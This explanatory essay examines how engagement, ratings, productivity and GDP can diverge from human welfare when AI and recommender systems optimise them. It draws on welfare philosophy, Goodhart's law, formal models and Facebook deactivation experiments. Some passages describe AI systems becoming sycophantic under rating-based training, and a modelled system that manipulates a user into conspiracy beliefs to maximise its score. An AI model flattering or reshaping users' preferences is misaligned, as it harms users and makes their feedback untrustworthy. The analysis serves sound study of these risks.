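# Measuring whether AI deployment improves human welfare when engagement, productivity and GDP point elsewhere

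## What do "better off" and the usual measures of AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now reaches most people through ordinary products, such as chatbots that answer questions and draft text, recommender systems that choose the next video or post, and assistants inside office software. The companies that build these products, and the investors and governments that back them, judge the products mostly by how many people use them and for how long, how highly users rate them, how much faster people work with them, and how much they add to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. These measures are fairly easy to obtain and useful for many purposes. Whether the products improve people's lives is a separate question and much harder to measure.

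In May 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a group of experts to propose indicators that would complement GDP. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), uses AI as one of its examples. The group wrote that faster productivity growth may arrive together with mass unemployment and new weapons, so it would be "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. *GDP up, satisfaction down* (Lennon, 2026), an article from the UN's news service, reports that Guterres repeated the point at the launch. Both statements assume that there is something else to judge AI by, but philosophers have long disagreed about what that is.

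### Three accounts of welfare

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of goodness with the example of a gift to a development charity. The gift may be morally good and may help its recipients, but whether giving it is good for the giver is still an open question. One can assess welfare over a whole life or at a particular time, and the answers may differ. This matters for products that make someone's evening more pleasant without improving their year. Philosophers usually call welfare "well-being", but survey researchers use that word more narrowly, for what people report about their mood, life satisfaction or mental health. It therefore helps to use "welfare" for how well a life goes and "well-being" for what the surveys record.

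Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasant over painful experience. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought the value of an experience depended on how long it lasted and how intense it was. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing she was plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake because people want to do things, not only experience doing them. Hedonists reply that this intuition may be unreliable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing their view after a quick look at this one case.

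Anyone who accepts hedonism, even roughly, will want to measure welfare by asking people how they feel. Researchers call the answers subjective well-being. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides subjective well-being into life evaluation (such as satisfaction with life), affect (feelings and emotional states) and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose) in its guidelines for national statisticians (OECD, 2025). By the OECD's count, close to 90% of its member states collect life-satisfaction data in national household surveys. Affect fits hedonism best. A life-satisfaction score is a person's judgement of her life, and it may have as much to do with whether she is getting what she wants as with how she feels.

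Desire theorists hold that welfare consists entirely in getting what one wants. Their account explains what is wrong with Nozick's machine, because the would-be novelist wants to write a novel and never writes one on the machine. But the theory's current popularity comes more from economics. Pleasure and pain are private and hard to compare between people, so economists came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices and value in money.

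Desire theories face the problem that people can want things that do them no good. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure, creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and causes severe suffering in anyone who then goes without. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day, but it is hard to see what she gains. Desire theorists can reply that desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict, take priority. This reply doesn't cover people who have never known an alternative, such as a monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to stay because he cannot picture any other life. So some desire theorists appeal to what a person would want if she knew all the facts. These changes make the theory more plausible, but they also make it harder to tell from people's behaviour whether they are better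 off.

The measures that go with this account are choices and prices. In economics, a person's revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, and her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. The two can conflict, as when someone opens an app every night but says she wishes she did not. To put a value on a preference, economists use consumer surplus, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* defines as the difference between the most a person would pay for a good and its actual price. For something she already has, researchers can ask for her willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment she would take to give it up. The lab uses such answers to value AI tools as part of GDP-B, a proposed companion to GDP that adds the benefits consumers get from new and free goods.

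Objective list theorists name several things that make a life better, such as health, knowledge and friendship, and deny that these all reduce to pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. Critics find this elitist because it implies that some things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. A hybrid view weakens this objection by holding that the goods on the list benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them. Other defenders accept that the theory is elitist, but point out that it could still be true and that it wouldn't justify interfering in other people's lives.

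In practice, official statisticians rely heavily on lists, whatever their philosophical views. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) uses ten dimensions, including housing, health, knowledge and skills, and social connections, according to IISD's *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP*. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed 31 indicators. The economist Amartya Sen developed a related approach based on capabilities, meaning the freedom and possibilities that people have to satisfy their needs. Combining the items on a list is difficult because somebody has to decide how much friendship is worth a given amount of health. A summary that the United Nations (2026) published in September reports that some governments and other contributors favoured no headline number, others a few, and others a single composite index.

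### What the usual numbers record

Engagement means recorded use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. Companies log it automatically, and engineers need it to plan capacity, find faults and see whether anyone uses a new feature. Product managers use it to choose between versions, advertisers to decide what a slot is worth, and investors to judge growth. Treating engagement as evidence of welfare relies on revealed preference, here the assumption that people would not keep coming back to a product unless they got something out of it.

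User ratings are thumbs up or down, stars, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. They record approval of a reply or product when the user is asked. Developers use them to compare models and to train them to give the kinds of replies people prefer. A rating is a narrow kind of stated preference, because the question is about the answer on the screen and not about the user's life over a longer period.

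Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour of work. The draft text of the United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling GDP and related figures, names total hours worked as the preferred measure of labour input. Employers and AI researchers often use the word more loosely to mean how quickly a person finishes a task. Task speed helps a manager decide whether to buy a tool, but economists use output per hour across a firm or a country to assess how much an economy can produce, and one can improve without the other.

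GDP has the most exact definition of the four. BEA (2020), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, describes it as the total market value of the goods and services that the country produces in a year. To calculate it, statisticians take the value of each producer's output and subtract the goods and services that the producer used up along the way. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and uses $40 of flour and electricity adds $60. The sum of these amounts over all producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies, is GDP. Adding up spending gives the same total:

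GDP = household consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The accounts deliberately leave out the cooking, cleaning and childcare that members of a household do for one another. According to the draft, counting this work as production would add large non-monetary flows that obscure what is happening in markets. It would also make everyone who does the work self-employed, so unemployment would be virtually impossible by definition.

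Within those limits, GDP works as a measure of the scale of economic activity. Its American users include the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates recessions, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, and the Congressional Budget Office (BEA, 2024). Official productivity statistics use GDP as an input, so anything GDP omits is missing from them too. International organisations use GDP or national income per head to decide which countries qualify for loans and aid. Growth has also done a good deal for welfare. The UN group credits it with enabling governments to invest in health systems and schools, and so indirectly with longer lives and lower infant mortality.

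But GDP's makers have never offered it as a measure of welfare. Simon Kuznets, who pioneered national accounts in the United States, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely" be inferred from its national income. IPSP (2026), the International Panel on Social Progress, opens its discussion of household income with this warning. *Measuring Economic Welfare* quotes the 2008 edition of the international standard, which "makes no claim" that GDP measures welfare. The drafts for 2025 differ in how firmly they put this. In the first chapter, compilers advise that GDP "cannot and should not" serve as a direct measure of well-being, while in the next, the United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, they mention only "limitations". Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, adds that production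 and welfare may often move together, but that the association breaks down for digital goods, which cost almost nothing to copy and are often free to consumers.

### One user and her numbers

Suppose Maria writes reports for a consulting firm. A year ago she started using a free chatbot, and she now spends an hour a day with it. She gives it the top rating whenever she is asked to rate it. A report that used to take her five hours now takes four. She has cancelled a $15-a-month proofreading service, and she sees her friends one evening a week, down from two.

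| Measure | What it registers about Maria | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | About 30 hours of use a month, from none | Up |
| User rating | Top marks | High |
| Task speed | Four hours a report, from five | Up |
| Output per hour | Depends on what she does with the hour saved | Up or flat |
| GDP | $180 a year less on proofreading, nothing on the chatbot | Slightly down, unless she spends the money elsewhere or her firm sells more reports |
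| Consumer surplus | A tool that she values, at no charge | Up |
| Mood and life satisfaction | Quicker work and a pleasant hour, set against less company | Unclear |
| Social connection | One evening with friends, from two | Down |

In a 40-hour week, Maria used to write eight reports, or 0.2 an hour. If she now writes ten, her productivity, measured as output per hour, rises to 0.25, and GDP rises too, provided clients buy the extra two. If she writes eight and goes home after 32 recorded hours, her productivity also rises to 0.25, but GDP doesn't change, and she gains a free day. If she writes eight and stays at her desk for the full 40 hours, neither figure changes, though her week may be much less tiring.

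People who agree on every fact about Maria's week could still disagree about whether she is better off. If she enjoys her hour with the chatbot more than she enjoyed the second evening out, and is also relieved to have shorter reports, a hedonist will conclude that she is. A desire theorist who looks only at her daily choices will agree, since she keeps choosing the chatbot. But if Maria, when she thinks about her life as a whole, wants above all to keep her old friends close, a desire theorist who gives priority to wishes of that kind may count her as worse off. On an objective list, she has lost some friendship and gained some leisure and perhaps some knowledge, so the verdict depends on how much weight each is given.

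If Maria had already lived far from her friends, or had spent the hours she saved on her children, she would be better off on nearly any account of welfare, but her engagement and ratings would be exactly the same.

### Three ways a proxy can fail

Minutes of use, ratings, task speed and GDP are proxy metrics when used to judge welfare, because they are easy to measure and stand in for something harder to measure. The simplest way a proxy can fail is by leaving something out. Neither Maria's usage log nor her output reflects the lost evening with friends, and collecting those figures more carefully would not change that. An omission can even make a harm look like a gain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that accidents and pollution can raise GDP, because the accounts include spending on repairs and clean-up. In principle, the remedy is to measure the missing thing as well.

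Gaming, or over-optimisation, is a different problem, and it can spoil a proxy that worked well at first. Suppose Maria originally stayed longer on days when the chatbot helped her more, so minutes were a fair sign of help. The company then tests many versions and keeps the one that raises minutes most. That version ends every reply with another question, and Maria now spends eighty minutes instead of an hour but gets no more help. Training on ratings carries a similar risk. If users reward flattery, the model may become sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter users whether or not this is warranted. Selecting on the number is enough to cause these problems, even if nobody intends them, and theorists have built formal models of how this happens. A second metric helps less here than it does against omission, because the company can optimise that one too.

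Averages can mislead even when the measure is perfect and nobody has gamed it. If nine of ten users each gain one point on a ten-point welfare scale and the tenth loses four, the average change is (9 − 4) / 10, a gain of half a point. A company that reported only this figure would be accurate but would hide serious harm to one user in ten. The draft national accounts standard similarly warns that aggregates and averages often conceal changes within a population. Breaking the results down by group or by size of effect would reveal the tenth user's loss, but only because she is in the data. Maria's friends, who have lost an evening a week of her company, may never have opened the chatbot, in which case no breakdown of user data would include them. Economists call such a loss an externality, a harm that one person's choice imposes on others.

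## Why can a measure rise while welfare falls?

Economists, computer scientists and statisticians have modelled how gaming makes a proxy that once tracked welfare unreliable, and under what conditions a proxy stays reliable.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates it with colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so they could breed and supply more tails.

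*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a user's rating of a chatbot reply equals the reply's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Picking the highest-rated reply then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error, so a reply rated four points above average will typically be only two points better than average. The gain is smaller than the rating suggests, but picking by rating does no harm, since higher-rated replies are still better on average.

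Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so a rule that links readings to storm damage can fail in the worst storms. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to track. A teacher who alters grades doesn't improve anyone's learning, and an engineer who slows a chatbot down lengthens sessions without helping anyone. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims, such as the rat catchers, or video makers who work out which titles a ranking algorithm places highest.

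Over-optimising a measure may be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If such gaps are fairly common (a "long tail" in statistics), pushing the measure to its extreme can harm the goal.

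### Splitting effort between usefulness and compulsion

A small invented example shows how a good measure can turn bad. A designer has an amount of effort B to divide between making an app more useful (x) and making it more compulsive (y), with these results for the user:

engagement = 2√x + y

welfare = 2√x − 0.5y

Usefulness raises both engagement and welfare, with diminishing returns, while compulsion raises engagement but lowers welfare. The designer sees only engagement and tries to maximize it. Effort put into usefulness adds engagement at a rate of 1/√x, where x is the amount already put in, while effort put into compulsion always adds it at a rate of 1. The designer therefore works on usefulness until x reaches 1 and puts all further effort into compulsion.

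| Effort B | Usefulness x | Compulsion y | Engagement | Welfare | Highest welfare possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 | −0.5 | 4.9 |

Suppose a team had checked engagement against welfare while B was still below 1. They would have found that each point of engagement corresponded to exactly one point of welfare. Once B passes 1, each further point of engagement lowers the user's welfare by half a point, and at B = 6 she would be better off without the app. The team could not have discovered this by collecting more data in the early period, because the app contained no compulsion then. A proxy validated under low optimisation pressure, before designers have searched hard for ways to raise it, can fail under high pressure.

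The turning point depends on how much engagement each unit of compulsion adds. If each unit added only 0.2, the designer would keep investing in usefulness until B reached 25. So the example shows that a reversal is possible, but gives no reason to think that any particular product has reached one.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

The designer in that example adds something harmful, but leaving something out can be enough to reduce welfare. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simple model. In the model, people care about several attributes and always prefer more of each. An AI system can change the attributes, but its objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared pool of resources, so once the pool is fully used, more of one means less of another.

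Their illustration is a content recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer tells the system to maximise revenue plus quality.

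Suppose the recommender starts with 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for diversity and community well-being, and that none of the four can fall below zero. The squares add up to 100, so the resources are fully in use, and total utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, total utility rises at first, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The system's own score is then 10, and it can still raise that score by shifting more resources. It stops when revenue and quality have each reached about 7.1 and the other two have fallen to zero. Its score and total utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves total utility lower than at the start.

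The general theorem is that fully optimising any fixed objective that omits something people value will push total utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. The first is, loosely, that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute are enough for this, as long as increasing an attribute always takes a non-negligible amount of resources. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very far. The result applies to any optimisation method.

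The second condition may not hold for ordinary products, because users who can leave will not let their losses grow arbitrarily large. However, the option to leave protects users only from harms that they notice and connect with the product, and it does not protect non-users such as Maria's friends. The theorem also describes only the end point of optimisation, not when the damage begins, and it assumes that nobody revises the objective along the way.

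Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out an omission of this kind in apps that suggest places to go. These apps mostly score how appealing a venue is and take little account of the burden of getting there. A popular restaurant across town can therefore outrank a nearby café that would have left the user better off.

### Users who want two things at once

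None of this explains why people would keep using a product that does them no good. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she was hoping that someone would take it away. Even a host who cares only about his guests will make this mistake if he judges by what they eat. The model therefore assumes a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare, so that the problem arises without any conflict over profit.

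A user in the model looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four quantities describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that on reflection she still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks her into the next one before she reflects at all. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

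Her session has two parts. In one she is getting what she came for, and in the other she has had enough but cannot yet pull herself away. Adding the two parts gives, on average:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, she foresees this and stays away altogether.

Take v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and no moreishness (p = 0). She looks at two items on average and gains 4. If the platform raises p to 0.75, she looks at five items but gains only 1. If it leaves p at zero and raises q to 0.8, by finding content that holds her considered interest for longer, she also looks at five items but gains 10. The platform sees the same rise in engagement in both cases. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions reach six items at p = 0.8, where her gain is zero, and beyond that she quits. A company that tracked only session length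 would see steady improvement until she suddenly left, and would not know why.

In many cases moreishness and value rise together, since content that grabs people may also be more enjoyable. If v in the example rises by 2p, her utility climbs from 4 to 5 as p goes from zero to 0.5, and then falls. Engagement was also a sound guide up to a point in the effort-splitting example. Engagement can mislead even when nobody is acting on impulse, because people may spend longer on content that gives them less. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done.

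A platform can use other evidence to learn part of what session length doesn't show. It can ask people after a session how satisfied they are. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. It can ask how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. It can count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer people are a warning sign. It can also suggest a break during a session. People who still want more will carry on, so if many leave, they were probably staying on impulse. These methods require some judgement. For instance, minimising regretted time is a poor goal because regretted time is also zero for people who never visit.

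The model assumes that the user's considered preferences are her real ones. A desire theorist who gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole would accept this, but a hedonist would want to know how the three extra items felt to her. The model also assumes that she can correctly predict what a visit will be worth to her. If she is too optimistic, she will keep coming back after her gain has turned into a loss, and the company will not see a sudden departure to warn it of the problem.

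### Short-term measures and long-term effects

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because the outcomes that matter most to patients can take years to appear. They often rely on surrogate outcomes, earlier measurements that stand in for the later ones. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had amply shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. Trials of new blood-pressure drugs therefore only had to show that the drugs lowered blood pressure.

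Irregular heartbeats looked like an equally good surrogate, because patients who had more of them were more likely to die of heart disease and certain drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial assigned 1,498 heart attack survivors to one of two such drugs or to a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the investigators stopped the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to explain what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse.

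Correlation cannot rule this out, because it reflects how the surrogate and the outcome vary among people as they are and leaves open what else a treatment does. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. Suppose a company wants to use long chatbot sessions as a surrogate for welfare a year later:

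- Could the new feature harm users by some route that does not pass through session length, for instance by giving them worse advice?
- Could something else explain why users with long sessions do better, such as having more free time?
- Could the feature lengthen sessions for one group, say lonely people, when long sessions are a sign of benefit only in another, say students?

Anyone who can answer "probably not" to all three has some reason to trust the surrogate.

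Economists have turned this reasoning into an estimation method. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records the treatment and short-term results. The second covers different people and records the same short-term results and the long-term outcome. The researcher uses the second dataset to learn how to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term results and people's background characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups in the experiment.

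Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1. In older records, graduation rates are half a percentage point higher for each extra maths point and one percentage point higher for each extra reading point. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2 percentage points.

This estimate is valid under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires that the treated and untreated groups in the experiment be alike apart from the treatment, after adjusting for background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy requires that once the researcher knows a person's short-term results and background, knowing whether she received the treatment does not help predict her outcome. Comparability requires that short-term results predict the outcome equally well in both datasets.

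Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. It fails if the short-term results miss part of the treatment's effect on the outcome. For example, smaller classes may affect later earnings through social skills that test scores don't capture. Surrogacy can also fail when the short-term results do carry the whole effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured cause shared by the short-term results and the outcome is enough to bias the estimate. Researchers can't test surrogacy with the two datasets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the outcome.

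The method has had some success where researchers have been able to check it. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results of a job-training experiment in Riverside, California, and tried to predict them with data from three other places. Using six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records, they came close to the effects measured over nine years, and the standard errors on employment were 35% smaller. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have passed such tests.

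Predicting how AI products affect welfare from early signals would require records that link those signals to how people's lives went later. Even then, the link can change once teams start using the early signals as targets. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a workshop of 26 experts on online platforms. Engagement after seven days might predict engagement after sixty in past experiments. If a team then sent everyone a notification every seventh day, seven-day engagement would rise but would no longer predict sixty-day engagement.

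### When the product changes what people want

So far the user's preferences have stayed fixed while the proxy drifted away from them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers AI systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. He scores the first showing at −100 and, once he believes, each later one at +100. The total of these scores returns to zero after two steps and is positive from the third. If the system maximises this total and plans over more than two steps, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, and a survey taken afterwards would find him satisfied.

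Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences works only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the system has an incentive to keep him one, and would pull him back if he ever changed his mind. Initial preferences can also lead people into lives they dislike. Another of the examples, adapted from Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

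Judging by final preferences is even worse, since it ignores any objections the person had earlier. Carroll and colleagues think common ways of training language models on people's ratings resemble this, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery may already have swayed them. Changing how far ahead a system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it does not count the later loss of trust. Planning far ahead gives a system more time to influence people and more to gain from doing so.

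They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts and find that all of them either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. One of their own proposals accepts only behaviour that every version of the person would judge at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. But people often use a product because they want it to influence them. The mathematics alone can't distinguish the conspiracy theories from piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. The numbers can be the same in both cases, but most people would approve of the lessons.

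The accounts of welfare differ here, and better data would not settle the disagreement. A hedonist can set preferences aside and compare how Bob feels with how he would have felt. Someone who counts knowledge as part of a good life will say that Bob has lost something, even if he is content. A desire theorist has to decide which of the two Bobs' preferences count. Carroll and his co-authors remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

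### When proxies remain good guides

Most product changes are small, and short-term measures seem reliable for these. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought effects rarely reverse between the short and the long run. They cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix in which two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as two-month results 95% of the time. They also list exceptions, such as changes to how a feed weighs content quality. There is little published evidence, and companies tend to stop experiments early when the results look bad, so the long-running ones are not a representative sample.

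The theoretical models give more general conditions. In the two-preference model, maximising engagement nearly maximises utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. In the model of incomplete objectives, optimisation is safe if the system keeps everything outside its objective at current levels, but someone must first know what those things are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time also produces steady gains, if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

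Other researchers would limit how hard a system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several such proposals. The effort-splitting example shows how much welfare this might sacrifice. Capping effort at 1 keeps welfare at 2. Allowing effort of 6 but forbidding compulsion raises welfare to 4.9, and engagement becomes a perfect guide to welfare again because only usefulness can increase it. A company that can identify and block the harmful route does much better than one that only caps effort, but a company can cap effort without knowing what the harmful route is.

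Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate because researchers had followed patients long enough to count heart attacks and strokes. The platforms in the workshop have made comparable checks, but against long-term business outcomes, such as whether users are still active after six months. Their results support using short-term engagement to predict long-term engagement. Testing whether either one predicts welfare requires experiments that measure welfare too.

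## Does engagement show that a recommender system is good for its users?

Researchers have run most experiments of this kind on social media. Since 2018 they have paid people to leave platforms, helped them limit their screen time, and compared ranked feeds with unranked ones. Most of these studies recorded what participants did and also asked them how they felt or what they wanted.

### How a feed ranks posts

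The recommender system behind a typical social media feed uses past behaviour to predict how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen for that reaction, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

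Suppose a recommender scores posts by giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of getting a like from Maria and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2. A stranger's insulting post about politics has a 2% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.62 and ranks above the photo. The formula gives a reply the same value whether Maria is thanking a friend or arguing with a stranger.

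Users can also tell a platform directly what they want, but platforms receive few such signals. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the controls on TikTok, whose feed learns from signals such as how long people watch each video. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to get rid of unwanted content, but TikTok had put the option where users were unlikely to find it.

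Ranking by predicted engagement raises engagement. *Bonsai* (2025) cites Twitter figures showing that a group of users the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Going by revealed preference, people prefer ranked feeds.

### Four weeks without Facebook

If time spent on Facebook is a good measure of its benefits, people who give it up should feel worse. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They randomly assigned American users to groups, so that later differences could be attributed to the treatment, and paid one group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections.

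Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. Their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people normally differ on an outcome. A gain of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The group also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

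The well-being survey suggests that the average user was slightly better off without Facebook. Yet when the researchers asked people how much they would need to be paid to give it up for four weeks, the median answer was about $100. Taken at face value, this willingness to accept implies that Facebook was worth about $100 a month to a typical user.

Both results could be right, because the price may cover things the survey left out. Someone might pay to keep up with the news or with distant relatives even if doing so does nothing for her mood. A desire theorist would count that as a benefit, but a hedonist would not. The two figures also summarise different things, and a median price and an average change in mood can leave out how many users gain from Facebook and how many lose.

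The other possibility is that people misjudge what life without Facebook would be like. After four weeks away, participants asked for less money to stay off it again, and Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual methods may overstate consumer surplus. This evidence is suggestive, but the lower price could mean either that people had learned something about their own welfare or that their habit had weakened. Participants also assumed their friends would still be on Facebook when they named a price, so their answers can't show what they would pay to keep it if everyone else had left.

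### The 2020 election experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election with Meta, which owns both platforms. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks. The academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

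Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes, some of which would look positive by chance. Reason (2025), an American magazine, made this point in criticising a post on X that emphasised both figures.

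These effects are small: they would move the median user to about the 52nd percentile, and on average they are equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, more than four times the Facebook effect. But the control groups' mood worsened by only 0.07 to 0.09 SD around the election, and leaving either platform offset more than half of that decline.

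How people used the time they freed up helps to explain why the effects were small. Those who let the researchers track their phones spent 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, but moved about three quarters of that time to other apps. People who left Instagram gained no time offline. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, so it can't show how people would feel without recommender systems.

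The effects also seem to differ between groups. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while leaving Facebook had a larger effect on people over 35. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are best treated as leads for further research. Heavy users did not gain significantly more from leaving than light users did, which makes it harder to infer either benefit or harm from minutes of use.

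The same data show that a company cannot reliably settle the matter by the cheaper method of checking whether its heaviest users are happier. When the researchers ignored the random assignment and instead compared heavier and lighter users, or followed the same people over time, their estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Hundreds of studies of social media and well-being rely on correlations like these.

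### How much use do people wish they could avoid?

Leaving a platform altogether is a blunt test, because a product can be worth having even if people use it too much. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to estimate how much use is excessive by users' own standards. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

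One treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit, since using less now makes people want to use less later.

The other treatment let people set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which most people could not immediately override. Setting a limit was optional and brought no reward. 78% of participants set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits in place to the end, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Their willingness to pay to restrict themselves suggests that they expected to use their phones more than they wanted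 to.

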